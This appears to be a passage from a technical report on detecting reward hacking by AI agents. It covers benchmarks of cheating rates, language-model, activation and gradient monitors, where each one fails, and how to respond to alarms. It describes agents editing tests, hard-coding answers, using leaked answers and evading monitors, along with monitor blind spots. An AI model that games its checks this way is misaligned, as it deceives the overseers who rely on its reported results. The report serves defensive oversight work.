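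The gap is real, but it could exist because the hidden tests are harder rather than because of gaming. To tell which, the validator needs the size of the gap on the same tasks before the optimisation. Here are two possible histories for the same agent.

| | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| After optimisation | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Before, if the hidden tests were always harder | 65% | 47% | 18 points |
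| Before, if the two were about equally hard | 65% | 59% | 6 points |

In the first history, the hidden pass rate rose by 13 points while the visible one rose by 15, so most of the gain carried over. In the second, the hidden pass rate rose by only 1 point. A validator who saw only the final gap could not tell the two histories apart.

The change in the gap has its own uncertainty. Suppose that beforehand, 40 tasks passed only the visible tests in the first history and 16 did in the second, while 4 passed only the hidden tests in each. If the validator treats the earlier and later gaps as independent, the 95 percent interval for the change runs from −7 to 11 points in the first history and from 6 to 22 in the second. A better method is to calculate the interval from the change in the gap on each of the 200 tasks, which usually makes it narrower. Wahi suggests the same subtraction for any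 proxy and reference that share a scale.

The paired method also works for comparing one model before and after training. On Sahoo and Shenk's 320 questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, give or take about 6.

Even a gap that has grown doesn't prove gaming, so somebody should read a sample of the 44 programs. A hidden test can fail legitimate code, for example by expecting a file name that the task never mentioned. The Beam developers used model-based judges to look for both solutions that exploited holes in the tests and hidden tests that relied on unstated assumptions.

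Many teams have far fewer than 200 tasks. In most of the suites Wahi describes, only four to eight cases would have been kept back from the optimiser, so each would have been worth 12 to 25 percentage points. On the largest suite, one round of optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this good evidence that the gain generalised, but 10.5 points is a net change of two cases. If no others changed, chance alone would move both in the same direction half the time. Repeat runs of an unchanged suite usually differed by no more than one case, which counts in favour of the gain.

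A small reference set is especially misleading when it was also used to choose the winning candidate. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an optimiser that rewrote the instructions of a judge model that looked for omissions in AI-written clinical notes. The winning version raised a false alarm on 2 of 22 complete notes, or 9.1 percent. On new data, it raised false alarms on 21.9 percent of complete notes and flagged only 23.0 percent of omissions, so it could barely distinguish complete notes from incomplete ones. A judge with a true false-alarm rate of 21.9 percent would flag two or fewer of 22 complete notes about 11 percent of the time, and choosing among several candidates made it more likely that one would get such a low rate by luck.

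### Following both measures during training

A validator who can score every answer on both measures doesn't have to wait for the end of training. Sahoo and Shenk define two running statistics. One is the rolling correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the most recent answers, 128 of them in their experiment. It should be close to 1 if the proxy is healthy and drift towards 0 or below if the model is gaming it. The other is the regret gap:

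regret gap = (rise in proxy since the start) − *α* × (rise in true reward since the start)

Here *α* converts units of true reward into units of proxy. Sahoo and Shenk estimate it from the first tenth of training as the covariance of the two rewards divided by the variance of the true reward, assuming that the rewards still move together at that stage. The regret gap then stays at 0 as long as the proxy rises no faster than *α* times the true reward.

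In the legal experiment, the correlation ended at −0.020 and the regret gap at 1.097, so the proxy had gained about 1.1 units with no matching gain in true reward. This comparison resembles Gao and colleagues' curves of proxy and gold reward. The correlation and the regret gap both suggest gaming, but both measures have weaknesses.

The correlation stayed near zero during training, so it doesn't show a once-useful measure becoming less reliable. Citations, jargon and length were presumably poor indicators of correct answers from the start. With 128 answers, chance alone can move a correlation about 0.17 either side of zero, so Sahoo and Shenk are right not to treat −0.020 as a negative relationship.

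The regret gap depends on the early stage of training being sound, but accuracy on a separate set of 84 questions fell from 50 percent at step 15 to 33 percent at step 45. Training lasted 476 steps, so this decline happened during the period that Sahoo and Shenk used to estimate *α*. It would be safer to set *α* by comparing the two rewards on a varied set of answers from before training.

A correlation can also fall when nobody is gaming anything. Suppose a grader's score is true quality plus an unrelated error with a standard deviation of 0.15. If quality varies between summaries with a standard deviation of 0.20, the correlation between score and quality is

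0.20/√(0.20² + 0.15²) = 0.80

Now suppose the program improves until nearly all its summaries are good, and the standard deviation of quality shrinks to 0.05. The grader makes the same errors as before, but the correlation between its scores and quality drops to 0.32. Quality varies less, so the errors account for more of the variation in scores.

The choice of cases can have the same effect on any measure of agreement. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) compares a judge model with people, using a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The statistic was 0.42 on 200 questions picked at random and 0.04 on 234 questions that the judge had flagged. The judge was the same both times, but its verdicts could vary only slightly among the flagged questions.

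The correlation also misses gaming that affects every answer equally. If the summariser adds the same flattering line to every summary and each grade goes up by 0.15, the correlation doesn't change. The averages reveal the gaming, because the average score rises by 0.15 and average quality does not. A validator should plot both averages and the spread of quality next to the correlation. If the correlation falls while the spread narrows and the gap between the averages stays steady, the fall is probably harmless.

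### Changing the wording, then the facts

When the grader is the only measure available, the validator can still find out what it responds to by editing work the grader has already scored. Rewording a summary or adding headings should leave the grade about the same, because the substance hasn't changed. The grade should fall if an edit damages the substance but keeps the form, for example by swapping two figures. The January 2026 revision of *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) uses stress tests of the evaluator to detect gaming.

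For the summariser, the results on 100 old summaries might look like this. The figures are invented.

| Edit | Change in average grade | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Reword, keep every fact | +0.01 | As it should be |
| Add a confident opening sentence with no facts in it | +0.09 | The grader pays for tone |
| Make one figure wrong | −0.02 | The grader hardly checks figures |

If most of the new summaries have such an opening and few of the old ones did, tone could account for up to 0.09 of the rise from 0.70 to 0.85. Removing the openings and grading the summaries again would test this, just as trimming the summaries tested the effect of length.

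A test of this kind should catch the earlier case from Wahi's production system, where a judge's pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent with no gain in precision. The judge compared each explanation of a contract defect with a human reviewer's explanation. A language model used as an optimiser rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed preamble full of terms the judge tended to reward. Wahi could have tested the preamble's effect by adding it to the old explanations. If their pass rate had jumped as well, the terms alone would have explained the gain.

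Damaging the substance is just as informative, because judges can give high scores to work with serious faults. One of Wahi's judges gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a program that kept claiming memory without releasing it, a fault that crashes a busy service. A human expert gave it 1. A validator could plant a similar fault in good code and check whether the score changes. *RubricRobustness* applies the idea to graders that mark answers against a long list of criteria. It reverses statements, removes parts or adds off-topic text in answers they have already scored.

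A stress test can mislead because an edit meant to change only the form may also change the meaning, so people should compare a sample of the edited texts with the originals. The test also finds only the weaknesses that somebody thought to look for. And because it measures the grader, it shows which weaknesses the program could exploit, but not whether it does. Running the same edits on work from before and after the optimisation shows how much the program has come to depend on those weaknesses.

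### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

Another approach is to set a task where honest work and gaming produce visibly different results. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes existing programming problems and changes the tests so that they contradict the instructions. In the "one-off" version, one test checks for a wrong value, for example 3 where the right answer is 2. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two different results for the same input. The agent is told to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so any pass means it broke a rule.

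Such tasks need checking too. Zhong and colleagues ran the altered tests for the SWE-bench problems, which are real bugs in large programs, on the original correct solution and on an empty one, both of which should fail. They discarded 8.8 percent of the one-off tasks and 3.4 percent of the conflicting ones because one of the two solutions passed.

GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but on only 2.9 percent of one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, which consists of short, self-contained problems. The conditions also made a large difference:

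- **Wording:** On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 92 to 1 percent when the prompt told it to stop and report faulty tests.
- **A way out:** On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the rate fell from 54 to 9 percent when the agent could hand the task to a human. This helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.
- **Access:** Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, but it also lowered scores on the original, honest tasks.

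A validator can hide an impossible case among ordinary ones. Wahi calls this a canary and discovered its use by accident. One of the 47 contract cases wrongly required the agent to report a full stop as a serious violation, which an agent reading the contract honestly would not do. Scores of 47 out of 47 therefore exposed the copied answers. In the follow-up paper, Wahi warns that passing a canary should lead to an investigation but does not prove cheating. A bug in the grader can produce the same result, and an agent that cheats only now and then may never pass the canary. Owners should also leave canaries out of the quality score, since the agent is supposed to fail them.

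*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes each task look possible and adds a shortcut, because an agent that meets an obviously broken test might reasonably try to repair it. In one task, the agent must work out where a photograph was taken using visual clues alone, but the image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. The agent is counted as cheating if it tries to read the file, but not if it just notices the pointer.

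CheatBench has ten categories, including mathematics, creative writing, board games and software. Its overall cheating rate is the unweighted average of the ten category rates, and in September 2026 it ranged from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for Grok 4.7. Agents that said they suspected an honesty test did not cheat less. Phan and colleagues caution that a low rate shows only that an agent did not take the planted shortcuts.

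### Why published cheating rates disagree

Cheating rates depend on the kind of task, even within one benchmark. In CheatBench, some models rank differently by their cheating rate on software tasks than by their overall rate.

| Model | All ten categories | Software only |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 5% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 50% |

Muse Spark 1.3 has the lowest overall cheating rate of the three but cheated most on software. One model's rate is also a poor guide to another's, even when both come from the same developer. The overall rate was 47 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 72 percent for GPT-6 Sol, and 46 percent for Claude Fable 5.1 but 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5.

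The same model can have very different cheating rates on different tests. GPT-5's rate was 76 percent on the altered SWE-bench tasks in ImpossibleBench and 0 percent on the software tasks in CheatBench. In both sets, an agent has to fix a problem in an existing program. But ImpossibleBench counts passing a contradictory test as cheating, while CheatBench counts looking for the existing fix in the program's history, and an agent may be prone to one and not the other.

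An overall cheating rate also depends on how much each category counts. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in all of CheatBench's office-work tasks and 2 percent of its board games, so its overall rate would change a great deal if the categories had different weights. The software around the model can also affect the rate. When Phan and colleagues replaced the developer's own agent program with a general-purpose one, Muse Spark 1.3's average rate over nine categories rose from 41.6 to 96.6 percent, while GPT-6 Astra's average hardly changed.

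The unit of counting also has a large effect. CheatBench's software category counts a task as positive if the agent cheats in any recorded attempt. With five independent attempts per task, an agent that cheats in 10 percent of attempts would cheat at least once in about 41 percent of tasks.

Testers also differ in what they call cheating and how they find it. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, counts actions that exceed a task's scope or break its rules. Its automated monitor can miss cases, so it presents its rates as lower bounds. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's rate for GPT-5.4 as 14.1 percent. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an earlier audit of a cybersecurity benchmark that found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4 percent. That audit left out failed attempts, which *Every Model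 Cheats* includes.

A single published cheating rate is a poor predictor of how often an agent will cheat in a different system. It is more useful to run the same test, with the same wording and software, on the model before and after a round of optimisation. If the rate goes up, the optimisation has probably taught the model to take the kind of shortcuts the test measures.

### Benchmarks that give full marks for no work

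Public benchmarks can be gamed, which makes them risky reference measures even though they cost little and someone else wrote them. Researchers at Berkeley's Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence audited eight well-known benchmarks for AI agents. According to daily.dev, their automated agent achieved near-perfect scores without solving a single task. It scored 100 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a widely cited set of programming problems.

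The audit shows that a high score on these benchmarks, as they stood, did not prove that an agent had done the work. The researchers built their agent to look for weaknesses, so the audit is not evidence that any published result came from cheating.

Gaming during an evaluation can also harm outsiders. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an evaluation with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI identified reward gaming as a contributing factor.

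Before relying on a benchmark, a validator can run two checks on it. An agent that submits nothing, or the same meaningless text for every task, should score close to zero, and any marks it earns are due to the grading rather than ability. A known correct solution should earn full marks. A benchmark that passes both checks may still have subtler weaknesses, so the validator should also read some of the work behind a high score.

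## Reading the agent's work for signs of gaming

Reading 10,000 runs at ten minutes each would take one person about ten months of full-time work. Validators therefore usually have a monitor read every run, and then read the flagged runs themselves. Monitors use four kinds of evidence, each requiring more access to the agent than the last.

| Evidence | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|
| Outputs and tool calls | The transcript and the final files |
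| Written reasoning | The text the model writes before it answers |
| Internal activity | The numbers the model computes while it writes |
| Training gradients | The model's weights, and time to run a training calculation on each answer |

People outside the company that built the model often have only the transcript. The results below also come from agents that were not trained against the monitor, and such training can teach an agent to evade the monitor.

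### Outputs and tool calls

The simplest monitor is a language model with a prompt. It reads the task, the agent's answer and any tool calls (commands the agent gave to other software), then estimates the probability that the agent was gaming. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, October 2026) tested six inexpensive models in this role. The RH-Detect benchmark combines eleven public datasets on reward hacking. The test used 5,021 transcripts from six of these datasets, and about half of the transcripts contained a hack.

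The main measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen hack higher than a randomly chosen honest transcript. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the other columns, a transcript counts as flagged if the monitor puts the probability of gaming at 50 percent or more.

| Monitor | AUROC | Honest transcripts flagged | Accuracy, multi-turn tool use | Accuracy, everything else |
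|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

The sixth model, Grok 4.1 Fast, became unavailable before the test was complete. GPT-5 Nano flagged so many honest transcripts partly because it gave high scores in general. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't reveal a badly placed threshold. If owners raised the threshold, they would get fewer false alarms but also catch fewer hacks.

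The four strongest monitors with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate on multi-turn tool use, in which an agent works through many steps with other software. These transcripts come from MALT, a dataset from the evaluation group METR, and TRACE, a set of synthetic coding-agent transcripts that people have checked. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) introduced TRACE, which covers 54 types of hack.

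Most of the lost accuracy came from missed hacks. Based on the published figures, Qwen 3.5 Flash caught about 94 percent of hacks in the other datasets but only about 70 percent in these two, while its false-alarm rate rose from about 2 to 9 percent. Quan and colleagues caution that the two datasets also differ from the rest in length, labelling and type of hack, so tool use may not be the cause. Still, their transcripts are the closest in the benchmark to the work of a deployed agent.

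The same four monitors judged 98 to 100 percent of the reward-tampering transcripts correctly. But all 334 transcripts came from a single arithmetic game, and every hack removed the same check from a test file, so the scores may not hold for other forms of wireheading.

An ordinary program can also monitor outputs. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave an open model, Qwen3-8B, competition programming problems. The model could edit the tests in one set-up and only read them in the other. One monitor used 15 features that mostly record how the tests had changed. Its AUROC was 0.988 when the model could edit the tests and exactly 0.500 when it couldn't, because the hacks were then in the solution itself, for example as hard-coded answers. Adding seven features that compare values in the code with the visible examples raised the second figure to 0.973. Such a program takes about a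 millisecond per run, but it can only find the kinds of hacks its designers thought of.

### What a pooled score hides

An AUROC calculated over a whole benchmark can be high even if the monitor can't distinguish a hack from honest work on the same task. Suppose an agent hacks 90 percent of its runs on problem A and 10 percent on problem B, with the same number of runs on each, and a monitor scores every run on A 0.9 and every run on B 0.1. If we pick one hack and one honest run at random, 81 percent of the time the hack comes from A and the honest run from B, so the monitor ranks them correctly. Another 18 percent of the time both come from the same problem and tie, which counts as half. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.90, although the AUROC on each problem alone is 0.50.

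Jiang and colleagues avoid this by calculating the AUROC separately for each problem and averaging the results. When they prompted Qwen3-8B to act as a monitor, its pooled AUROC was 0.922, but its average within problems was 0.785. Pooling can also make a monitor look worse. The monitor with 15 features scored 0.665 pooled and 0.816 within problems.

In RH-Detect, hacks make up roughly half of each dataset, so this distortion should be small. But almost three quarters of the transcripts behind the pooled score of 0.962 come from two datasets without any tool use, so a team that wants to monitor a coding agent should give more weight to the results on MALT and the TRACE dataset.

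Training a monitor on hacks from some sources can make it worse at detecting hacks from others. Quan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to detect hacks. Its AUROC was 0.997 when the test transcripts came from the same six datasets as the training transcripts. When they left one dataset out of training at a time and tested the monitor on it, training improved the AUROC on five of the six but lowered it from 0.869 to 0.729 on the sixth. A team that trains its own monitor should therefore keep at least one source of hacks out of training and use it for testing.

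### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and for some, this reasoning includes a plan to hard-code a result or look up an answer. A second model can read the reasoning to flag such plans and help estimate when gaming began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a monitor that reads three examples from each of 16 evenly spaced training steps. The monitor takes the earliest suspicious step as the onset if later steps support the suspicion.

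Reading only three examples per step can miss hacks. If 20 percent of the outputs at a step are hacks, three examples will include at least one only 49 percent of the time. If half are hacks, the chance is 88 percent. This method also dates the onset of hacking only to within a sixteenth of the run, so owners who need a more exact date can read more examples from steps around the first suspicious one.

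More seriously, the reasoning may not mention the hack. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) studies models trained on faulty rewards. The models hacked at least 59 percent of coding tasks and at least 93 percent of tasks with a length limit or a judging model. In the length task, some outputs were three times the limit, even though the reasoning was mostly about staying within it. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

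That study's monitorability score is the share of hacks caught multiplied by the share of honest runs cleared, and no model scored above 0.34 on any task. A monitor that cleared every honest run would score 0.34 if it caught about a third of the hacks.

The agent's reasoning can still be useful alongside the rest of the transcript. On 800 transcripts from RH-Detect, Qwen 3.5 Flash as the monitor had an AUROC of 0.977 with the full text and 0.950 without the reasoning. It had only 0.645 with the reasoning alone, but this probably understates the value of reasoning, since some transcripts came from models such as GPT-4o that write no separate reasoning. On a larger set, the weaker Qwen3.5-4B improved from 0.779 to 0.849 when Quan and colleagues removed the reasoning. Owners should test their own monitor with and without it.

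### Cutting the reasoning short

Another way to use the reasoning is to measure how much of it the model needed. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that models tend to exploit a loophole when that is easier than doing the task. A model that has found the answer in its prompt can give it at once, even if it then writes a page of plausible algebra.

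The test cuts off the reasoning at several points and makes the model answer immediately. At each cut, it samples one or more answers and averages their reward from the ordinary grader. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning kept. In this invented example, straight lines connect the points on the curve.

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Score |
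|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that works the problem out | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Model that uses a leaked answer | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

The threshold is the model's average score before training, on the assumption that it was not yet hacking. The method is called TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), but it is unrelated to the TRACE dataset in RH-Detect, so this report calls it the effort test.

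Wang, Joshi and colleagues built the loopholes themselves and trained small open models to exploit them. In one mathematics task, the correct answer appeared in the prompt, disguised as a problem number. In another, the grader accepted any negative number, so models learned to reason normally and then put a minus sign in front of the result. The effort test detected this because the models gave negative answers wherever it cut their reasoning short.

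To label the hacks that used a leaked answer, the researchers replaced that answer with a wrong one. If the model then failed, its earlier success had depended on the leak. They compared the effort test with a much larger model that read the full reasoning, scoring both by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of hacks caught and the share of alarms that are right. With leaked answers in mathematics, the effort test scored nearly 1.0 and the larger model about 0.7. In programming, the effort test scored about 0.6 and the larger model below 0.1.

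The test can also help find an unknown loophole. The researchers divided answers into two groups by their effort scores and asked a language model how the groups differed. It identified the problem numbers as the leak. The language model did not find the leak when they instead grouped the answers by the verdicts of the model that read the reasoning.

An outside validator with only finished transcripts can't run the effort test, which requires restarting the model partway through its reasoning and grading the new answers. The test is also reliable only if honest work requires the reasoning. A model can guess a multiple-choice answer early, and a model that habitually thinks for too long will look as if it is hacking. If the model was already hacking before training, the threshold will be too high. In one programming experiment, the smallest model wrote no reasoning at all, so there was none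 to cut short.

The effort test would help little with the summariser. A competent program can write a decent summary without much reasoning, so an early high grade could be due to either a good summary or just a confident tone.

### Activity inside the model

As a model writes each token, every layer of its network produces thousands of numbers called activations. An activation monitor is a small classifier that looks for patterns in these numbers. It needs access to the running model, but it can raise an alarm before the model finishes its answer.

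In March 2026, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao tested such a monitor on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*). They trained one version of each model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking, then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features, chosen here from about 8,000. These features are often easier to interpret than the raw activations.

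A simple classifier then learned to use the features to tell the two versions apart. It estimated the probability that each token came from the hacking version. The monitor averaged these estimates over the answer and the last four layers, and raised an alarm when the average reached 0.5.

Wilhelm and colleagues tested the monitor on held-out model versions whose training data contained 5, 10, 50 or 90 percent hacking examples. Measured against GPT-4o's verdicts on the answers, its F1 score ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the signal was strongest early in Llama and late in Qwen, so a monitor applied to only one part of the reasoning could miss it.

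The experiment's main weakness is that its labels record which version wrote the text, not whether a particular answer was a hack, so the classifier may partly have learned the hacking version's style. Its agreement with GPT-4o suggests that it learned more than that, but GPT-4o is an imperfect judge. The experiment also used only one dataset of hacks.

Jiang and colleagues labelled individual runs instead, using GPT-5.4 as the judge. A person with help from a language model checked 305 of the labels and agreed with 97 percent of them. Their activation monitor scores every token and averages the eight highest scores. It had an average AUROC of 0.987 within problems and added about 3 milliseconds per run. Halfway through the agent's last turn, the AUROC was already 0.917. A version that also used features of the final files reached an AUROC of 0.997 and caught 99 percent of shortcuts with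 a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

These labels count every attempted shortcut, including those that failed. For example, an agent can delete one failing test and still fail another. When Jiang and colleagues used only successful hacks as positive examples, their monitors learned to classify failed attempts as innocent. On problems where the agent could edit the tests, these monitors' AUROC for detecting attempted shortcuts ranged from 0.65 down to 0.13, where guessing would score 0.5.

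The runs came mainly from one 8-billion-parameter model, and its prompt told it to pass the tests "by any means necessary". Without that phrase, the agent still took shortcuts in 19.5 percent of runs where it could edit the tests. In runs where it couldn't edit them, the original prompt also said that hard-coded answers were acceptable. Without this encouragement, shortcuts dropped from 22 percent of runs to 0.9 percent.

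### Gradients

During training, a gradient gives the direction in which to change the weights to make a given text more likely. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (April 2026), Wang, Pham and colleagues calculate this direction for each finished answer without changing the model. They expect the gradients of honest and hacked answers to point in different directions, even when the text looks similar.

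A full gradient has billions of entries, so they calculate it only for small added sets of weights in five layers, and compress the result to 1,024 numbers. This is the answer's fingerprint. A clustering program then divides the fingerprints into two groups. Somebody reads the 16 answers nearest the centre of each group and decides which group is the hacking one. If *d*ₕ and *d*ₙ are an answer's squared distances from the hacking and non-hacking centres, its score is

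e^(−*d*ₕ)/(e^(−*d*ₕ) + e^(−*d*ₙ))

With distances of 0.5 and 1.0, for example, the score is 0.62.

The researchers tested the method on mathematics and programming tasks with leaked answers, like those used for the effort test, and on multiple-choice logic puzzles. In the puzzles, a right answer with faulty reasoning counted as a hack. These are approximate F1 scores for checkpoints where hacking had begun but did not yet dominate.

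| Task | Gradient fingerprints | Effort test | Model reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Programming | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics, early steps | 0.77 | At most 0.53 | At most 0.43 |

The comparison slightly favours the fingerprints, because the other two methods didn't involve inspecting examples. In the experiments, a language model inspected the examples instead of a person, and it overestimated how many were honest. On the programming tasks, it judged 94 to 100 percent of the answers it read from the better group to be honest, but only 55 to 59 percent of that group were honest according to the test with wrong hints. The model still picked the right group, because fewer than 10 percent of the answers in the other group were honest.

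On mathematics, the F1 score fell from 0.77 at step 5 to 0.16 at step 20, when over 90 percent of answers were hacks. The clustering program tends to make groups of similar size, which doesn't work when nearly every answer belongs in one group. Fingerprints are therefore better for finding gaming early than for confirming that it has become widespread.

The method is also slow. Wang, Pham and colleagues report about 2.8 minutes per answer on the logic puzzles, so 1,000 answers would take almost two days on similar hardware. But they found that gradients contained information that activations alone did not. Clustering the activations gave an F1 of 0.65 on mathematics at step 5, and training a linear classifier on them gave only 0.49. Activation monitors that work well on visible coding shortcuts may therefore not work on leaked answers in mathematics.

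### When most alarms are false

All these tests used data with plenty of hacks, but in normal use hacks may be rare. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 runs are gamed, and a monitor catches 90 percent of them and flags 3.5 percent of honest runs. Those rates are close to what Qwen 3.5 Flash achieved in RH-Detect. The monitor flags 90 of the 100 gamed runs and about 346 of the 9,900 honest ones, so

share of alarms that are right = 90/(90 + 346) ≈ 21 percent

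Half of the transcripts in RH-Detect were hacks, so the same rates make about 96 percent of alarms correct there. If 10 percent of runs were gamed, 74 percent of alarms would be correct. On multi-turn tool use, Qwen 3.5 Flash caught roughly 70 percent of hacks and wrongly flagged roughly 9 percent of honest runs. At those rates, if 1 percent of runs were gamed, only about 7 percent of alarms would be correct.

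An alarm is still useful when only 21 percent of the runs it flags are gamed. It narrows 10,000 runs to 436, and only about one unflagged run in a thousand is gamed. But owners shouldn't treat a flag as proof, or punish or discard every flagged run, because about four in five flagged runs are honest.

A second check on the flagged runs can help a great deal. If it has the same error rates as the first and the owners act only when both raise an alarm, the benefit depends on how often the two checks make the same mistakes, as with a grader and its reference measure.

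| Second check | Gamed runs flagged | Honest runs flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 346 | 21% |
| Unrelated mistakes | 81 | 12 | 87% |
| Repeats half of the first check's false alarms | 81 | 173 | 32% |
| Makes exactly the same mistakes | 90 | 346 | 21% |

Two language models that read the same transcript could easily end up in the third row. If an agent honestly repairs a broken test, both may flag the edited test file. A hidden test or a rerun with the leaked answer replaced is less likely to repeat the mistake. Owners can measure the overlap by running both checks on 2,000 runs that people have confirmed as honest. Each check should flag about 70. Two or three runs will appear on both lists if the checks' mistakes are unrelated, and about 35 will if the checks share half of their false alarms.

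Owners who are more worried about missed hacks than about false alarms can investigate every run that either check flags. If the two checks make unrelated mistakes, this catches 99 of the 100 gamed runs but also raises about 680 false alarms. It still catches only 90 if both checks miss the same hacks.

A single monitor can be sufficient if its false-alarm rate is very low. For example, Jiang and colleagues found shortcuts in 37 (0.9 percent) of their 4,000 runs without encouragement. The activation monitor flagged 27 of those 37 and only about four honest runs, so roughly 87 percent of its alarms were correct.

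The researchers had set the threshold to give a 1 percent false-alarm rate in their main test, but here the rate was 0.1 percent. In the runs where the agent could edit the tests, the same threshold flagged 3.0 percent of honest work. At that rate, the 4,000 runs would have produced about 119 false alarms, and only 18 percent of alarms would have been correct. Owners therefore need to measure the false-alarm rate on their own agent and tasks. To be 95 percent confident that it is below 0.1 percent, they would need about 3,000 honest runs without a false alarm.

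## Acting on an alarm and protecting the check

In the example with a 1 percent gaming rate, about four alarms in five were false. The loop's owners still have to act on an alarm before they know whether it is real. Their response should depend on the chance that the alarm is false and on how much harm would come from ignoring a real alarm or acting on a false one.

### When to halt

Let *p* be the probability of gaming, *F* the cost of halting an honest loop, and *M* the extra cost of letting a gamed one carry on. Halting costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average and carrying on costs *pM*, so the owners should halt and review when

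*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

If a needless halt counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 9, halting is justified when the alarm has more than a 10 percent chance of being right. An alarm that is right 21 percent of the time meets that threshold, since the average loss is 1.89 from carrying on and 0.79 from halting. The alarms from multi-turn tool use are right only 7 percent of the time, so carrying on has the lower average loss, 0.63 compared with 0.93. If a miss could do irreversible damage, counted as a loss of 99, the threshold drops to 1 percent and both kinds of alarm justify a halt. If an hour's reading would show whether the alarm is right, at a loss of 0.1, reading first is better than either halting or carrying on immediately, provided that the loop can do little harm in that hour.

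A halt can mean setting aside one run or stopping the whole training loop, and *p* differs between the two. For a single run, *p* is the share of such alarms that are right. For the loop, *p* is the probability that gaming is common enough to matter, and the best evidence is the number of alarms. The monitor in the example raised 436 alarms over 10,000 runs. If every run had been honest, it would have raised about 350, give or take 18, so chance alone does not explain the excess. A change in the tasks might explain it, since honest runs alone would produce 440 alarms if this month's tasks raised the false-alarm rate from 3.5 to 4.4 percent.

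Owners should agree on *F* and *M* before the first alarm, because afterwards anyone with a launch date to meet will tend to raise their estimate of the cost of a false halt.

### The order of response

Once the owners decide to halt, they can work through seven steps:

1. Copy the transcripts, grades, checkpoints and grader to storage that the agent can't write to.
2. Score the suspect work on a measure that the loop has never seen.
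3. Find the first checkpoint that shows the behaviour.
4. Roll back to a copy from before it.
5. Repair the reward channel if the agent was wireheading, or the proxy if it was gaming the metric.
6. Retrain from the clean copy, without the data that the affected versions produced.
7. Test the result on fresh measures that played no part in the earlier steps.

The first step is to copy the grading script, because patching it destroys evidence. Without a copy of the old version, nobody can reproduce the old grades.

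Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates the value of keeping old records. The company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations and found three cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems. In August, while assembling material for METR, staff noticed that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then ran a simple filter for signs of internet access over roughly 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million it picked out. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. If the company had deleted transcripts after six months, it probably would not have discovered the January incident.

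If the behaviour never goes away once it has appeared, the owners can find the first affected checkpoint by testing the middle one, discarding the half that can't contain the start, and repeating. This takes six tests for 64 checkpoints, and alarm records narrow the search further. According to its *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment across training steps and uses them to decide whether to continue or change a run.

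The behaviour usually begins before the first checkpoint where tests detect it. In the earlier grade-file example, edits make up half of all attempts after 26 rounds, but only about 2.7 percent ten rounds earlier. A sample of 50 attempts from that earlier checkpoint would contain no edits a quarter of the time. The owners should therefore roll back further than their tests suggest, particularly because the confidence-trained coding models recovered better from an early copy than from a late one. The onset of gaming is far too late a point to roll back to, because half of all attempts are already hacks by then.

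### What each repair can do

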